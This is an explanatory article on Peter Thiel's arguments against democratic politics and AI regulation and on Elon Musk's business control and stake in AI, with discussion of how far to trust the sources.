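# Peter Thiel and Elon Musk on technology, democracy and AI

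## Who Thiel and Musk are and what is in dispute

Peter Thiel and Elon Musk are American technology entrepreneurs who worked together at the online payment company PayPal in 2000 and have since also become political figures. Thiel argues that democratic politics threatens freedom and technological progress, and since 2023 he has argued that fear of artificial intelligence could lead to a world tyranny. Musk expects a superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking, and describes it as godlike. He doubts that people will control it, has asked governments to oversee it, and is trying to build it himself. The dispute is over who, if anyone, should be able to tell the builders of such systems to stop. Critics say both men's positions would leave that decision with the companies' owners.

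### Peter Thiel

Thiel was born in Frankfurt in 1967, grew up mostly in California, and took degrees in philosophy and law at Stanford. He co-founded PayPal in 1998 and ran it from 2000 until eBay bought it in 2002, according to his entry on Palantir's *Board of Directors* page. He also co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies, and has chaired its board since 2003. In 2004 he became the first outside investor in Facebook, and he sat on its board from 2005 to 2022. He has been a partner in the venture capital firm Founders Fund since 2005. *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* (Smiley, 2026), a hostile analysis for a Baptist news service, puts his fortune at $40 billion.

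Thiel's direct stake in AI rules is mainly through Palantir. The company's founders and executives keep disproportionate voting power, one of the complaints in the New York City Comptroller's *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment*. Palantir mostly builds its products around large AI models that other companies train, so a law aimed at the biggest model developers would affect Thiel indirectly, through Palantir's suppliers and any AI companies Founders Fund backs. A law on what police forces or immigration agencies may do with AI software would affect him much more directly.

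### Elon Musk

Musk, who grew up in South Africa, founded an online bank called X.com in 1999. In 2000 it merged with Thiel's company, and the combined firm became PayPal. Musk ran it for a few months before his colleagues replaced him with Thiel. The two stayed on good enough terms to pose with the PayPal logo that October. Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist* (2025) includes the Associated Press photograph.

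Musk founded the rocket company SpaceX in 2002, joined the electric car maker Tesla as its main investor in 2004, and has been Tesla's chief executive since 2008. In 2015 he helped found OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory and now the maker of ChatGPT; he left its board in 2018. He bought the social network Twitter in 2022, renamed it X, and in 2023 started his own AI company, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. xAI acquired X on March 28, 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public that June. Musk is also involved in Neuralink, which develops brain implants, and The Boring Company, which digs tunnels.

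Musk has much more control over SpaceX than over Tesla. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's dream to consolidate his business empire hit a wall* that Musk owns about 45% of SpaceX but casts more than 80% of the votes, while he controls only about a fifth of Tesla. His share of SpaceX's votes exceeds his ownership because the company has two classes of shares. Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each, while Class B shares carry ten, and Class B holders alone elect 51% of the board. Only Class B holders can remove Musk as chairman or chief executive, and he holds most of those shares, so in practice no one else can remove him.

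Tesla's shareholders could have blocked a merger with SpaceX, because the deal would have needed a majority of all outstanding Tesla shares. The two companies ended merger talks on December 7, 2026, because their negotiating committees could not agree on price. Musk had called the merger a good idea, but his conflict of interest kept him off both committees. Berkowitz (2026), in *Tesla, SpaceX won't merge after failing to agree to terms*, cautioned that the announcement might be a bargaining move, and put the companies' market values at roughly $1.79 trillion for SpaceX and $1.62 trillion for Tesla. The separation matters for AI because Grok, X and the Colossus data center all belong to SpaceX, where outside shareholders cannot outvote Musk, although Tesla works with SpaceX on chips and AI projects.

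SpaceX also now puts most of its capital spending into AI, which took $15.83 billion of the $18.37 billion total in the second quarter of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that Anthropic, a competitor that makes the Claude models, pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. A rule that slowed xAI would cost Musk money, and a rule that slowed Anthropic might too. The government, which would write any federal rule, is also one of SpaceX's most important customers, as Semafor noted.

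### What democratic constraint on AI consists of

Democratic constraint here means any limit that elected governments, or bodies answerable to them, place on what technologists may build or do. Much of it is ordinary law that doesn't mention AI. Various parties have sued SpaceX, or threatened to, over gas turbines that power its data centers in Southaven, Mississippi, alleging that it ran them without the required permits. SpaceX says it now has the permits, but concedes in its prospectus that losing in court could cut off power the data centers need. Regulators in several countries are also investigating sexually abusive images that xAI's products generated, and SpaceX has told investors it could lose access to some markets as a result, according to Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery* (2026).

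There are fewer laws written specifically for AI, and they are newer. SpaceX listed three of them as risks to xAI in its first filing, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026): the European Union's AI Act, a California law on frontier AI (the most capable models at any given time), and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

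The New York act is a fair example of what American states now require of AI developers. From January 1, 2027, developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework describing how they look for and handle severe risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. A first violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A company does not need the state's permission before it trains a model. The fine is also small for a company like SpaceX, which spent about $1 million on AI every eight minutes in the second quarter.

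International limits are at an earlier stage. On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and plans to use it to seek what Burnham calls a "Manchester Compact", covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The Prime Minister's Office published the plan as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. It is a plan for negotiations and currently imposes no obligations on companies. It matters to this dispute because an agreement among governments, made in the name of safety, is close to what Thiel warns against, unlike a reporting rule in one American state.

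### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about Thiel and Musk often treat three questions as one: whether democracy is good for freedom, whether governments should limit AI, and whether people can control a superhuman AI. Each needs a different kind of evidence. The debate over democracy and freedom is much older than computers, and the evidence is mostly historical. The case for limiting AI depends on the particular rule, including its drawbacks, the harm it prevents, and whether anyone can enforce it. Whether people can control a superhuman AI is largely an engineering question that no election can settle, though the answer should strongly influence how people vote.

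Answering one of these questions does not commit anyone to an answer on the others. Someone who believes in democracy can oppose the New York act because they think it adds paperwork without making anyone safer. An authoritarian government can limit AI through strict licensing without any democratic constraint. People who fear that a superintelligence would be uncontrollable might want governments to ban it, or might decide that a ban is hopeless and that it is more sensible to build it first, with better intentions than their competitors.

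Thiel deliberately links the questions. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) reported that, in lectures in Nashville in the autumn of 2026, he presented AI regulation as a step toward a "one world government". If he is right, the dispute over safety rules is really a dispute over liberty. He uses the name Antichrist, from Christian prophecy, for a person or system that wins world power by promising safety from technological catastrophe. Some critics also link the questions, but to challenge him. Fortune (2026) observed that this Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Peter Thiel. The remark gives a reason to suspect his motives, but it does not show that his argument is wrong, since he could have a financial interest in a conclusion that is true.

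Thiel argues that democracy conflicts with freedom, and he opposes government rules on AI. He says much less about whether people could control a superintelligence. Musk has made no comparable case against democracy and has asked for public oversight of AI. He doubts that humans will stay in control of the superintelligence he is trying to build.

The difference showed in practice in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the pace at which models gain new abilities. Musk publicly backed the call. Within weeks, Thiel told his Nashville audience that effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with many followers in AI safety, "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI."

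### How far to trust the sources

Thiel and Musk have made many public statements, and the record of them varies in quality. Signed essays are the best sources, because the author chose the words, had time to reconsider them and cannot claim that a reporter misheard. They include Thiel's 2009 essay on freedom and democracy and, more recently, his essay on the Antichrist in the religious magazine *First Things*. Fortune treated the *First Things* essay as a formal statement of belief. Essays can still go out of date, and a sentence from 2009 is weak evidence of what someone thinks in 2026 unless he has repeated it.

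Recorded interviews are nearly as reliable for exact wording, because anyone can play them back. But people speak loosely, and an answer often makes sense only alongside the question, which a ten-second clip usually leaves out.

Musk does much of his arguing in posts on X. It is easy to verify what he posted and when, but harder to tell how seriously he meant it, because he jokes, exaggerates, and gives probabilities that he revises a few months later. A view he has repeated over several years, in interviews as well as posts, deserves far more weight than any single post.

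The wording is least certain in Thiel's lectures, where he has said some of his most striking things. Fortune's *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private sold-out lectures at a club* (2025) explained beforehand that his four San Francisco talks that autumn would be off the record, with no public transcript or recording. Recordings leaked anyway. The Washington Post reviewed some, The Advocate cites transcripts that The Guardian published, and a writer for the libertarian magazine Reason listened to the whole series for *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025). With that many outlets working from audio, there is little doubt that he made the main claims, but the accounts differ in emphasis. Reason's writer heard a "surprisingly libertarian" warning about government overreach. Newser, summarizing the Post, led with the climate activist Greta Thunberg and with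 Thiel's phrase for critics of AI, "legionnaires of the Antichrist". Both accounts can be accurate, but a reader who saw only one would get a rather different impression of Thiel.

The Nashville lectures need even more care. Politico obtained recordings of the September 28 and October 5 talks, but Smiley counts four talks, on consecutive Mondays. Thiel's representatives did not answer Politico's request for comment. Tuddenham's quotations are third-hand because they come from Politico's report. Where Thiel makes the same point in a lecture and in a signed essay, the essay is safer to quote.

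Company filings are reliable on who owns what, because a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can be sued, but they are a poor guide to anyone's convictions. SpaceX tells investors that if people come to see AI as too disruptive, the result could be "governmental or regulatory restrictions or prohibitions" on its use. Lawyers write such passages to cover every risk they can think of, so this one is not evidence that Musk expects a ban or would oppose one.

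## Thiel's case that freedom must escape democratic politics

Thiel made his fullest case against democratic politics in April 2009 in *The Education of a Libertarian*, a short essay for Cato Unbound, an online journal of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. Critics still quote one sentence from it against him: "I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible." He reached that conclusion in several steps, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

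### How the argument runs

Thiel wrote that he had been committed since his teens to "authentic human freedom as a precondition for the highest good," but that his view of how to achieve it had changed. At Stanford in the late 1980s he started a student newspaper, whose best result was helping to end the university's speech codes. Looking back, he thought the paper had mostly encouraged people who already agreed with it. In Manhattan in the 1990s he came to think that free-market politics had poor prospects, because capitalism "simply is not that popular with the crowd." As he saw it, government guarantees had encouraged reckless borrowing before the 2008 financial crisis, and governments responded to the crash with more borrowing and more government. He decided that educating the public had become "a fool's errand."

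Put in order, the argument is:

1. Freedom requires free markets and a small state.
2. Most voters don't want free markets.
3. Argument and education won't change enough of their minds.
4. Democratic politics will therefore not produce freedom.
5. Existing states leave no truly free place to move to.
6. People who want freedom must therefore create new spaces beyond the reach of politics, and new technology is the way to create them.

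The economist Albert Hirschman used the term "exit" for leaving rather than staying and arguing. The sixth step also makes Thiel a techno-libertarian, someone who thinks new technology is a better way than elections or law to expand individual freedom and shrink the state.

The argument depends mostly on steps 2 and 3, which are claims about what people want and whether they will change their minds, so evidence can count against both. Step 4 is therefore a prediction about how elections will go, although the word "compatible" makes it sound like a point of logic.

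### Three frontiers and a race

Thiel named three places where technology might open a new space for freedom. The first was cyberspace. He wrote that PayPal's founders had wanted to create a world currency outside government control, and that companies like Facebook were letting people form communities that crossed national borders. He admitted that these worlds are virtual and that "any escape may be more imaginary than real." The second, outer space, offered unlimited room, but rockets had improved little since the 1960s, and he did not expect libertarian settlements there before the second half of this century.

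Thiel considered seasteading, the building of permanent settlements on ocean platforms, less certain than the internet but much more realistic than space travel. He had already offered half a million dollars to start a nonprofit for it, according to Wiener (2021), in *What is it about Peter Thiel?*. The nonprofit's director was Patri Friedman, a programmer and grandson of the economist Milton Friedman.

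Friedman supplied the theory in the same issue's lead essay, which Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* reproduces. He described government as an industry with almost no competition, because founding a new government means winning a war, an election or a revolution, and moving away is expensive for citizens who dislike the old one. He argued that ocean platforms would make both easier. People could start small states cheaply, and a dissatisfied household could detach its floating home and take it to another jurisdiction.

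This theory can work even if few people go to sea. Thiel made the point in an interview with Cavanaugh, in *'We Are in a Surprisingly Libertarian Moment'*, when he said that California would be even worse run if its residents could not leave. "The freedom to leave is one of the most fundamental freedoms," he said. A government that can lose its taxpayers has a reason to treat them better, including those who stay.

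Thiel did not think technology would win by itself. He warned against "technological utopianism", by which he meant the belief that technology has a will of its own and guarantees a freer future. He instead described a close and "deadly race between politics and technology" whose result might depend on "a single person who builds or propagates the machinery of freedom." This view gives individual founders enormous importance. Someone who wants technology to win such a race can speed up technology, but can also go into politics to slow the other side down, an option Thiel didn't discuss in 2009.

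### Women's votes, and whether he wanted to end democracy

In the passage that caused the most anger, Thiel called the 1920s the last decade in American history when one could be "genuinely optimistic about politics." Since 1920, he wrote, the number of welfare beneficiaries had grown and women had gained the vote. He called these groups "two constituencies that are notoriously tough for libertarians" and said these changes had made "capitalist democracy" an oxymoron.

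After the backlash, Thiel added a statement, which Cato Unbound printed beneath the essay. He described the remark as "a commonplace statistical observation about voting patterns" and said it would be absurd to suggest that women would lose the vote, or that this would solve anything. He did not think that "any class of people should be disenfranchised", but he had "little hope that voting will make things better." He did not withdraw his historical claim that women's votes had helped to make capitalism and democracy incompatible.

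The text of Thiel's essay supports reading it as a claim that democracy tends to produce unfree results, rather than as a call to abolish democracy. Thiel proposes no replacement for elections, no limit on who may vote and no plan for taking power. He advises libertarians to go somewhere else. Slate's critic took him to be turning against a public that would not support unregulated capitalism, and Wired's thought he was stating openly what other technology executives only worried about in private. The neoreactionary writers Nick Land and Curtis Yarvin, who later used the essay, added the call to replace democracy themselves.

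The milder reading leaves out how some of Thiel's projects would affect people who stay in a democracy. A seastead would leave everyone else's government as it was, but a private world currency would mean, in Thiel's words, "the end of monetary sovereignty." Governments would lose control of money whether or not their voters had agreed to it. He also hoped that new online worlds would "force change on the existing social and political order." People would go on voting, but their votes would decide less. Thiel treats leaving a democracy and weakening one from outside as the same project.

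### What he means by freedom

Thiel never defines freedom, but he seems to mean being left alone, mainly by the state. He lists things he opposes, including confiscatory taxes, totalitarian collectives and the belief that everyone's death is inevitable. In the added statement, he describes politics as interference in other people's lives without their consent. In Big Think's *Why Peter Thiel is a Libertarian*, he explained being a libertarian as supporting free markets and holding rather more liberal views on most social issues.

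Under that definition, freedom conflicts with democracy almost automatically, because any tax that a majority imposes on an unwilling minority makes someone less free. But many people also count a say in the rules they live under as part of freedom. For them, a country that denies women the vote is less free than one that does not, whatever its tax rate. Jason Sorens, a libertarian who founded a project to move other libertarians to New Hampshire, raised this objection in his reply to Friedman in the same issue. He agreed with much of the criticism of politics but called the end of racial segregation and the emancipation of women "immensely important 20th-century advances in freedom."

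The 1920s are an odd decade for Thiel to miss, even by his own narrow definition of freedom. Prohibition made selling alcohol a crime nationwide throughout the decade. In 2009, Thiel's first example of an attack on rights was that Americans went to prison for using mild drugs. Southern states also enforced racial segregation by law in the 1920s.

The definition also gives little weight to interference by private parties. In the dispute over SpaceX's gas turbines in Mississippi, the permit rules restrict the company in order to protect people who breathe the air nearby. Removing those rules would make the company freer but could leave its neighbors with less control over their own lives.

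Thiel has a serious point against people who treat democracy and freedom as the same thing. His examples of violated rights were imprisonment over drugs, torture and compulsory bank bailouts, and an elected government was responsible for all of them. Majorities can take away a minority's liberties. But most democracies have constitutions and courts for that reason, so the danger is at least as good an argument for limiting what majorities may do as for leaving democratic politics.

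### Whether voters are the obstacle

Thiel gave no figures for his claim about voters, but Friedman cited surveys in which at most 16% of people hold libertarian beliefs, and noted that the libertarian candidate Ron Paul won only 1.6% of Republican convention delegates in 2008. These numbers are good evidence that a thoroughly libertarian party can't win a national election, but much weaker evidence that voters never choose more freedom, because someone who rejects libertarianism as a whole may still want lower taxes or legal marijuana.

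Brian Doherty, an editor at Reason who has written a history of the libertarian movement, replied in Cato Unbound that democratic politics had already produced lower taxes, lower tariffs in many areas, the end of old controls on trucking and airlines, and medical marijuana in some states. He called it a "long, slow, so far largely failed slog", but thought an America with ten times as many libertarians would be very different. The legal scholar Ilya Somin added the end of the military draft, which Friedman's grandfather had helped bring about. Friedman admitted that he had gone too far in calling advocacy useless, though he still thought it could never bring a substantially freer society within a lifetime.

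Sorens offered the example of Britain's Corn Laws, which were repealed in 1846 when Prime Minister Robert Peel ended tariffs on grain against his own party's wishes. The repeal is a good example of persuasion defeating an organized interest, but it doesn't illustrate democracy well because most British men and all British women could not vote at the time.

Thiel's dating of the decline to 1920 is also weak. Congress enacted the modern income tax and created the Federal Reserve in 1913, seven years before a constitutional amendment gave women the vote nationwide. Both were steps toward a larger federal government, taken when the electorate was overwhelmingly male.

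In the autumn of 2010, about eighteen months after the essay, Thiel told Cavanaugh that it was "a surprisingly libertarian moment", more libertarian than he would have expected two years earlier. He remained pessimistic about elections and said that politics becomes libertarian only "as an absolute last resort."

Dan Greenberg, a Republican state legislator in Arkansas, wrote the most direct defense of ordinary politics. He noted that his state's laws depended on 135 legislators and a governor, and that anyone who wanted different laws could try to become one of those 136 people or help someone else do it. Libertarians would never win every seat, but they could win enough to block bad programs and pass some good ones. Some of the arguments for staying out of politics, he wrote, "smell like an excuse for avoiding work." Friedman answered that building cities on the ocean was much more work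 than kissing babies, and that a few seats in a state legislature would not abolish the federal tax agency. The two men wanted different amounts of change. Greenberg's route has had some success in making a country moderately freer, but neither side could point to a method that had produced a fully libertarian one.

### What became of the exits

Other contributors doubted that exit could avoid politics. Doherty asked whether nation-states would tolerate free communities nearby, and concluded that even a tiny enclave might need a public that believed in leaving it alone, which Thiel had given up on. Sorens warned that a free society would "annoy or even enrage powerful people," and that a seastead's leaders might have to ban some activities, such as making methamphetamine, to avoid an invasion. To keep that power, Sorens added, they would want to avoid governing democratically. A settler who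 had moved to escape the state could then end up under a seastead government with fewer checks than the one at home.

Friedman thought the danger was manageable because the United States intervenes abroad over only a few offenses. He named weapons research, harboring terrorists, drug exports and anonymous banking. The last is awkward for Thiel because PayPal set out to provide something close to it.

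PayPal's history supports this. According to Wiener, Thiel had said that a digital wallet could bring about "the erosion of the nation-state". At first the company didn't register as a bank or collect information about its users, which made it convenient for gambling and pornography. It later banned those payments, and after its sale to eBay it became a convenient way to move ordinary government money. When Cavanaugh asked whether this meant there was no escape from the dollar system, Thiel replied, "It's not easy to escape," and called the regulatory problems formidable. Bitcoin, which appeared a few months before his essay, has come much closer to the original idea, but its owners still live in countries that tax and regulate them.

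Seasteading has made less progress. Somin noted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Patri Friedman on “Seasteading” and the Supposed Failure of Libertarian Political Activism* that earlier attempts to found libertarian states had "failed miserably", and that Friedman was betting on new technology to change that. Doherty had found that even enthusiasts were rarely firm about wanting to live on an early platform. French Polynesia signed an agreement in 2017 to explore a floating settlement, but let it lapse amid local opposition. In 2019 the Thai navy towed away a floating cabin off Phuket that its occupants had said was outside Thai jurisdiction. When Wiener profiled Thiel in 2021, the groups Thiel had funded were still hoping to build their cities.

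Rockets have improved faster than Thiel expected, largely because of SpaceX, in which his Founders Fund invested. But SpaceX sells heavily to the American government, so the state has helped open this frontier too.

### The stagnation thesis

Thiel gave a different reason to worry about democracy in 2011 with his stagnation thesis, the claim that progress outside computing has slowed badly since about 1970. He set it out in "The End of the Future", which appeared in National Review on October 3, according to The Stanford Review's *Is It the End of the Future?*. He argued that travel had stopped getting faster, energy had become more expensive, and American wages had barely grown since 1973. Packer's *No Death, No Taxes* describes Thiel pulling out an iPhone, refusing to call it a technological breakthrough, and saying, "Compare this with the Apollo space program."

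The thesis bears on democracy because Thiel thinks elected legislatures depend on growth. Ngo and Nixon, who compiled his public remarks on progress, quote several of his explanations. Legislators pass laws by trading favors so that each group gets a little. This works while the economy grows, since most groups can gain at once. Without growth there must be "a loser for every winner", the losers suspect a racket, and compromise breaks down. His historical example is the 1930s, when growth stopped and several countries became fascist or communist. Thiel, who had described democracy as a threat to freedom in 2009, says here that stagnation could destroy it.

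He blames elected governments for much of the slowdown. In a 2012 debate with Eric Schmidt of Google, he said that government had "outlawed technology". He argued that a new drug cost $1.3 billion to get through the Food and Drug Administration, supersonic jets were too noisy to be legal, and nobody could build new kinds of nuclear reactor. Engineers, he said, had moved into computing and finance because the law still let them try things there. His favorite contrast was Bill Gates, who started Microsoft in 1975 without officials checking whether the code was safe. He is more careful in the 2011 article, where he suggests three possible reasons for the shortage of new drugs: obstructive regulators, weak scientists and the complexity of human biology.

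If Thiel is right about both growth and regulation, democracies can get stuck in a cycle. Governments restrict technology, growth slows, voters fight over what is left, and the fighting makes it harder to lift the restrictions. Democratic limits on technology would then harm democracy itself. The argument should interest people who don't share Thiel's libertarianism. But it depends on regulation being a main cause of the slowdown, which has to be judged by the later evidence on growth and democracy.

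In 2015 Thiel extended his doubts to AI, saying it was "still quite a bit further away than people think." This mistake does not refute his thesis, which has always made an exception for computing, but it shows that he can underestimate the one field he thought was healthy.

Thiel also made a concession in the 2011 article that surprised other libertarians. "The state can successfully push science; there is no sense denying it," he wrote, citing the Manhattan Project and Apollo as proof. Reason's *The Future Has Been Called Off, Says Venture Capitalist Peter Thiel* quoted the passage and answered, "Wow." Thiel still thought government did too much, but now he also thought it had lost the ability to do large things well. Few members of Congress had technical training, and he knew of no leader in either party who would cut welfare spending to pay for major engineering.

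Apollo is an awkward example for Thiel. Postrel points out in *Peter Thiel Is Wrong About the Future* that a majority of Americans thought the program worth its cost only in July 1969, the month of the landing. Worries about stagnation were also common in the 1960s. An elected government carried out the project Thiel most admires amid public doubts much like those he now treats as a sign of decline, so voters' skepticism alone cannot be what stops such projects.

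### Monopolies and founders

*Zero to One*, the 2014 book Thiel wrote with Blake Masters, is about building companies, but it also has a political side. It distinguishes copying what already works, or going "from 1 to n," from doing something new, or going "from 0 to 1." According to The New Atlantis, the book presents America as in a crisis of innovation, so it continues from where the 2011 article ended. Thiel's proposed solution is a new company with a monopoly.

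Thiel uses "monopoly" to mean a company so much better than the rest that no one else offers a close substitute. He argues that firms in fierce competition lose their profits and can think only about surviving the month, while a monopolist has the money and time to plan years ahead and pay for ambitious research. This is why he claims that "competition and capitalism are opposites," a line quoted in Washington Free Beacon's *The Future and Its Enemies*. He also wants founders with strong authority and intensely loyal staff, and he compares the best start-ups to "slightly less extreme kinds of cults." A founder can commit a company to a plan that would take decades, while Thiel thinks a bureaucracy of interchangeable professionals rarely looks that far ahead.

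In Thiel's argument, the founder can decide on a large project and see it through, where an elected legislature has failed. The founder is the individual from the 2009 essay who might win the race against politics, now running a company. Antitrust law, which lets governments block mergers or break up dominant firms, would take away the profits that pay for the plan, and so would shareholders or regulators who could overrule the founder.

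The Free Beacon's reviewer objected that Thiel dismisses decades of economic research on the benefits of competition. His theory also requires competition when one monopoly replaces another. He writes that progress is "a history of better monopoly businesses replacing incumbents", but newcomers can replace incumbents only if they can enter the market. A dominant company may use its money to buy them or shut them out. Antitrust law, at its best, keeps the market open to newcomers that could become the next monopolies.

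Thiel's theory of exit raises a further difficulty, because it treats people's freedom to leave as the main check on bad government. Customers can usually leave a company more easily than citizens can leave a country, but a monopoly in Thiel's sense has no close substitute, so its customers have nowhere comparable to go. The more successful the company, the less the freedom to leave protects them. In a democracy they can still vote for a government that will regulate the company, which is the form of control Thiel trusts least.

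### From exit to the state

Thiel never strictly followed his own advice to escape politics. Palantir already had the CIA's venture capital arm as an investor and later sold its software to the New York police. He also gave money to Ron Paul's 2012 presidential campaign. But until 2015 he still talked as if progress would come from outside politics. That year he told the economist Tyler Cowen that he was "somewhat pessimistic" about government reversing the stagnation, and that his plan was not to go to Washington and "beg the regulators to be more reasonable."

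In the same interview, Thiel said he would much rather abolish most government regulation and keep the Federal Reserve than keep the regulations and have an alternative currency such as PayPal's or Bitcoin. This undercuts the 2009 essay, because he valued changing the rules at home more than the escape he had once tried to build, and only someone with political power can abolish regulations.

In July 2016 Thiel endorsed Donald Trump at the Republican convention in Cleveland. The part of the speech that Ngo and Nixon reproduce draws on the stagnation thesis. Thiel said that America's government "was once high tech, too", but that its nuclear bases "still use floppy disks" and its new fighter jets could not fly in the rain. He said that Silicon Valley would not accept such incompetence and that "we must not accept it from our government." Thiel had earlier called politics hopeless, but he was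 now asking voters to choose a president who would make the state work. Wiener suggests that Thiel may have seen in Trump "a way out of stasis."

Thiel still doubted democracy after taking part in it. In February 2024, he told Cowen (2024), in *Political Theology*, that he was "still mostly a libertarian." He also compared America in the 2020s with Germany in the 1920s, said he suspected that democracy was exhausted, and called for questions "very far outside the Overton window," the range of opinions that the public treats as acceptable. He didn't say what should replace democracy.

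Later that year he was also more hopeful about what individuals could do in politics. In 2009 he had written that individuals' choices might still be decisive in technology, "unlike the world of politics," but now he told the journalist Bari Weiss that "it does matter what people do" and that there was room for human agency in world affairs. The economist Benn Steil quotes the remark in *Fukuyama, Thiel, and the Revenge of the Last Man*, an October 2026 Council on Foreign Relations article.

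Steil also describes Thiel's appearance at the Aspen Ideas Festival in June 2026 with the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. Fukuyama, worried by Trump's treatment of Congress and the courts, warned against abandoning the institutions that had sustained democracy. Thiel said that American democracy had "gone haywire", but he blamed socialists in the Democratic Party. Steil writes that their rise had led Thiel to finance Trump, JD Vance and other Republicans who promised to deregulate technology. Wulfsohn (2026), in *Billionaire Peter Thiel stuns liberal crowd*, reports that Thiel traced the disorder to stagnation, which had left younger Americans feeling stuck.

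Thiel reportedly also said at Aspen that the founders built the presidency to be "more powerful than King George III," though nobody recorded the panel, so the wording may not be exact. The historical claim is half right. No British monarch vetoed a law after 1708, so a president who uses the veto exercises a power that George III in practice did not. But Congress can override the veto and remove the president, who must also face an election every four years. Alexander Hamilton listed such differences in the *Federalist Papers* to reassure readers that the office was not a monarchy.

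Whether all this revises or contradicts the 2009 view depends on the part in question. Thiel's goal is much the same, since he still wants technologists to be able to build without asking a majority for permission. He also never went back to believing that most voters could become libertarians. Supporting Trump didn't require that belief, because Trump didn't campaign as a libertarian and the plan needed only enough votes to elect a candidate who would loosen the rules. To that extent, Thiel changed his method. Slowing politics down from inside had always been a possible move in the race he described between politics and technology.

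Strengthening the presidency contradicts the task Thiel set in 2009, "to find an escape from politics in all its forms", because he objected to politics for interfering with people who have not consented. Thiel can answer that a strong president might dismantle agencies and so interfere less. He has also argued that technology's growing political influence breaks up entrenched "power centers", according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. But the presidency would remain powerful after the deregulation was finished, and the next election may give it to the socialists he fears.

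Using the state also gives up the main appeal of exit. Friedman had promised that people could live by their own ideals "without having to impose them on others", and Thiel had recommended "peaceful projects that some consider utopian." Voters who disliked seasteads could ignore them, but when a president repeals a safety rule, the repeal also applies to the people who voted to keep it.

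## Thiel's case that regulating AI leads to world tyranny

In 2009 Thiel worried that majorities would keep choosing less freedom, and he looked for somewhere to escape them. Since 2023 he has warned of a world government that no one could escape. He thinks fear of AI and other technologies could persuade people to accept such a government, which he describes in the language of Christian prophecy. Most steps in his argument are still ordinary political claims, so a reader with no religious beliefs can judge them.

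### The argument in steps

Thiel gave nearly all of the argument in his own words on October 8, 2024, in a filmed interview with Peter Robinson of the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Since 1945, people have been able to build technology that could end civilization. Nuclear weapons came first, and engineered diseases and AI may follow.
2. Fear of such a catastrophe makes people want "peace and safety" more than almost anything else.
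3. One country's limits can't provide that, because someone could build the dangerous thing elsewhere. Only a world authority could enforce limits everywhere.
4. The authority would have to watch everyone. To stop people from programming dangerous AI, Thiel said, it would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere."
5. Nobody could escape it and no outside rival could check it, so it would become a tyranny.
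6. People who call for global limits on technology therefore help to build a tyranny, mostly without knowing it.

Thiel calls the catastrophe Armageddon, after the site of the final battle in the Book of Revelation, and he calls the tyranny the Antichrist. The Bible uses the word "antichrist" only in the letters of John, for people who deny Christ. Later Christians applied it to other figures, including the "man of lawlessness" in Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians. In the same letter, a force called the *katechon* in Greek holds this man back for a time. Thiel uses the word for states and political movements that keep a world tyranny from forming. His main example is anti-communism during the Cold War.

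Thiel's claim that a world authority would become a tyranny applies his old argument about exit to the whole planet. Californians can move to Texas, but nobody could move out of a world state, which Thiel compared to "East Germany with no escape." Moving to space might not provide an escape either. In June 2025, Thiel told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that Musk had stopped believing in Mars as a political refuge because Earth's government and its AI would follow the settlers there.

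Thiel takes from people he opposes the claim that only a world authority could enforce limits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in a 2019 paper that some future invention might destroy civilization by default, and that preventing this could require much stronger policing and global governance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for two decades, has called for an international ban on the largest AI training runs, backed if necessary by air strikes on data centers that violate it. Thiel accepts much of their reasoning about what complete safety would require, but concludes that such safety isn't worth the global control it would take. Bostrom's paper is less of a manifesto than Thiel makes it sound, since it also discusses the dangers of surveillance.

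Thiel does not deny that the technologies are dangerous, but he objects to how people frame the choice. A 1946 film about the atomic bomb used the slogan "one world or none", which makes the choice one between world government and extinction, so people choose the government. "Antichrist or Armageddon" describes the same two outcomes as evils. Thiel says this version sounds crazier but is more hopeful, because it leads people to look for a third way.

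He also told Robinson that people should be "way more worried about the Antichrist because no one's worried about it." This inference is weak because neglect does not make a danger more likely, though it may make an extra hour spent thinking about the danger especially useful. Researchers on catastrophic risk also have not ignored world tyranny. In 2008 Bostrom co-edited a book on global catastrophes that included a chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan on the danger of permanent totalitarian rule.

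Thiel has two further arguments against this trade. A world government set up to control AI might fail to do so. He said it could be "a fantastic communist government" and its AI could still go mad. He also argues that a society that gave up new technology for safety would stop growing, which he expects would push its politics toward autocracy, as he says happened in the 1930s.

### What he took from Girard, Schmitt and Solovyov

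Thiel now warns against trading liberty for safety, but after the September 11 attacks he thought some of that trade was unavoidable. In *El Momento Straussiano*, the Spanish translation of his essay "The Straussian Moment", Thiel (2007) asked what to do once technology let a small number of people kill on an unprecedented scale. He wrote that the West's vulnerability had made a new compromise necessary, with more security and less freedom, and he dismissed the American Civil Liberties Union's devotion to inviolable rights as an unworkable anachronism.

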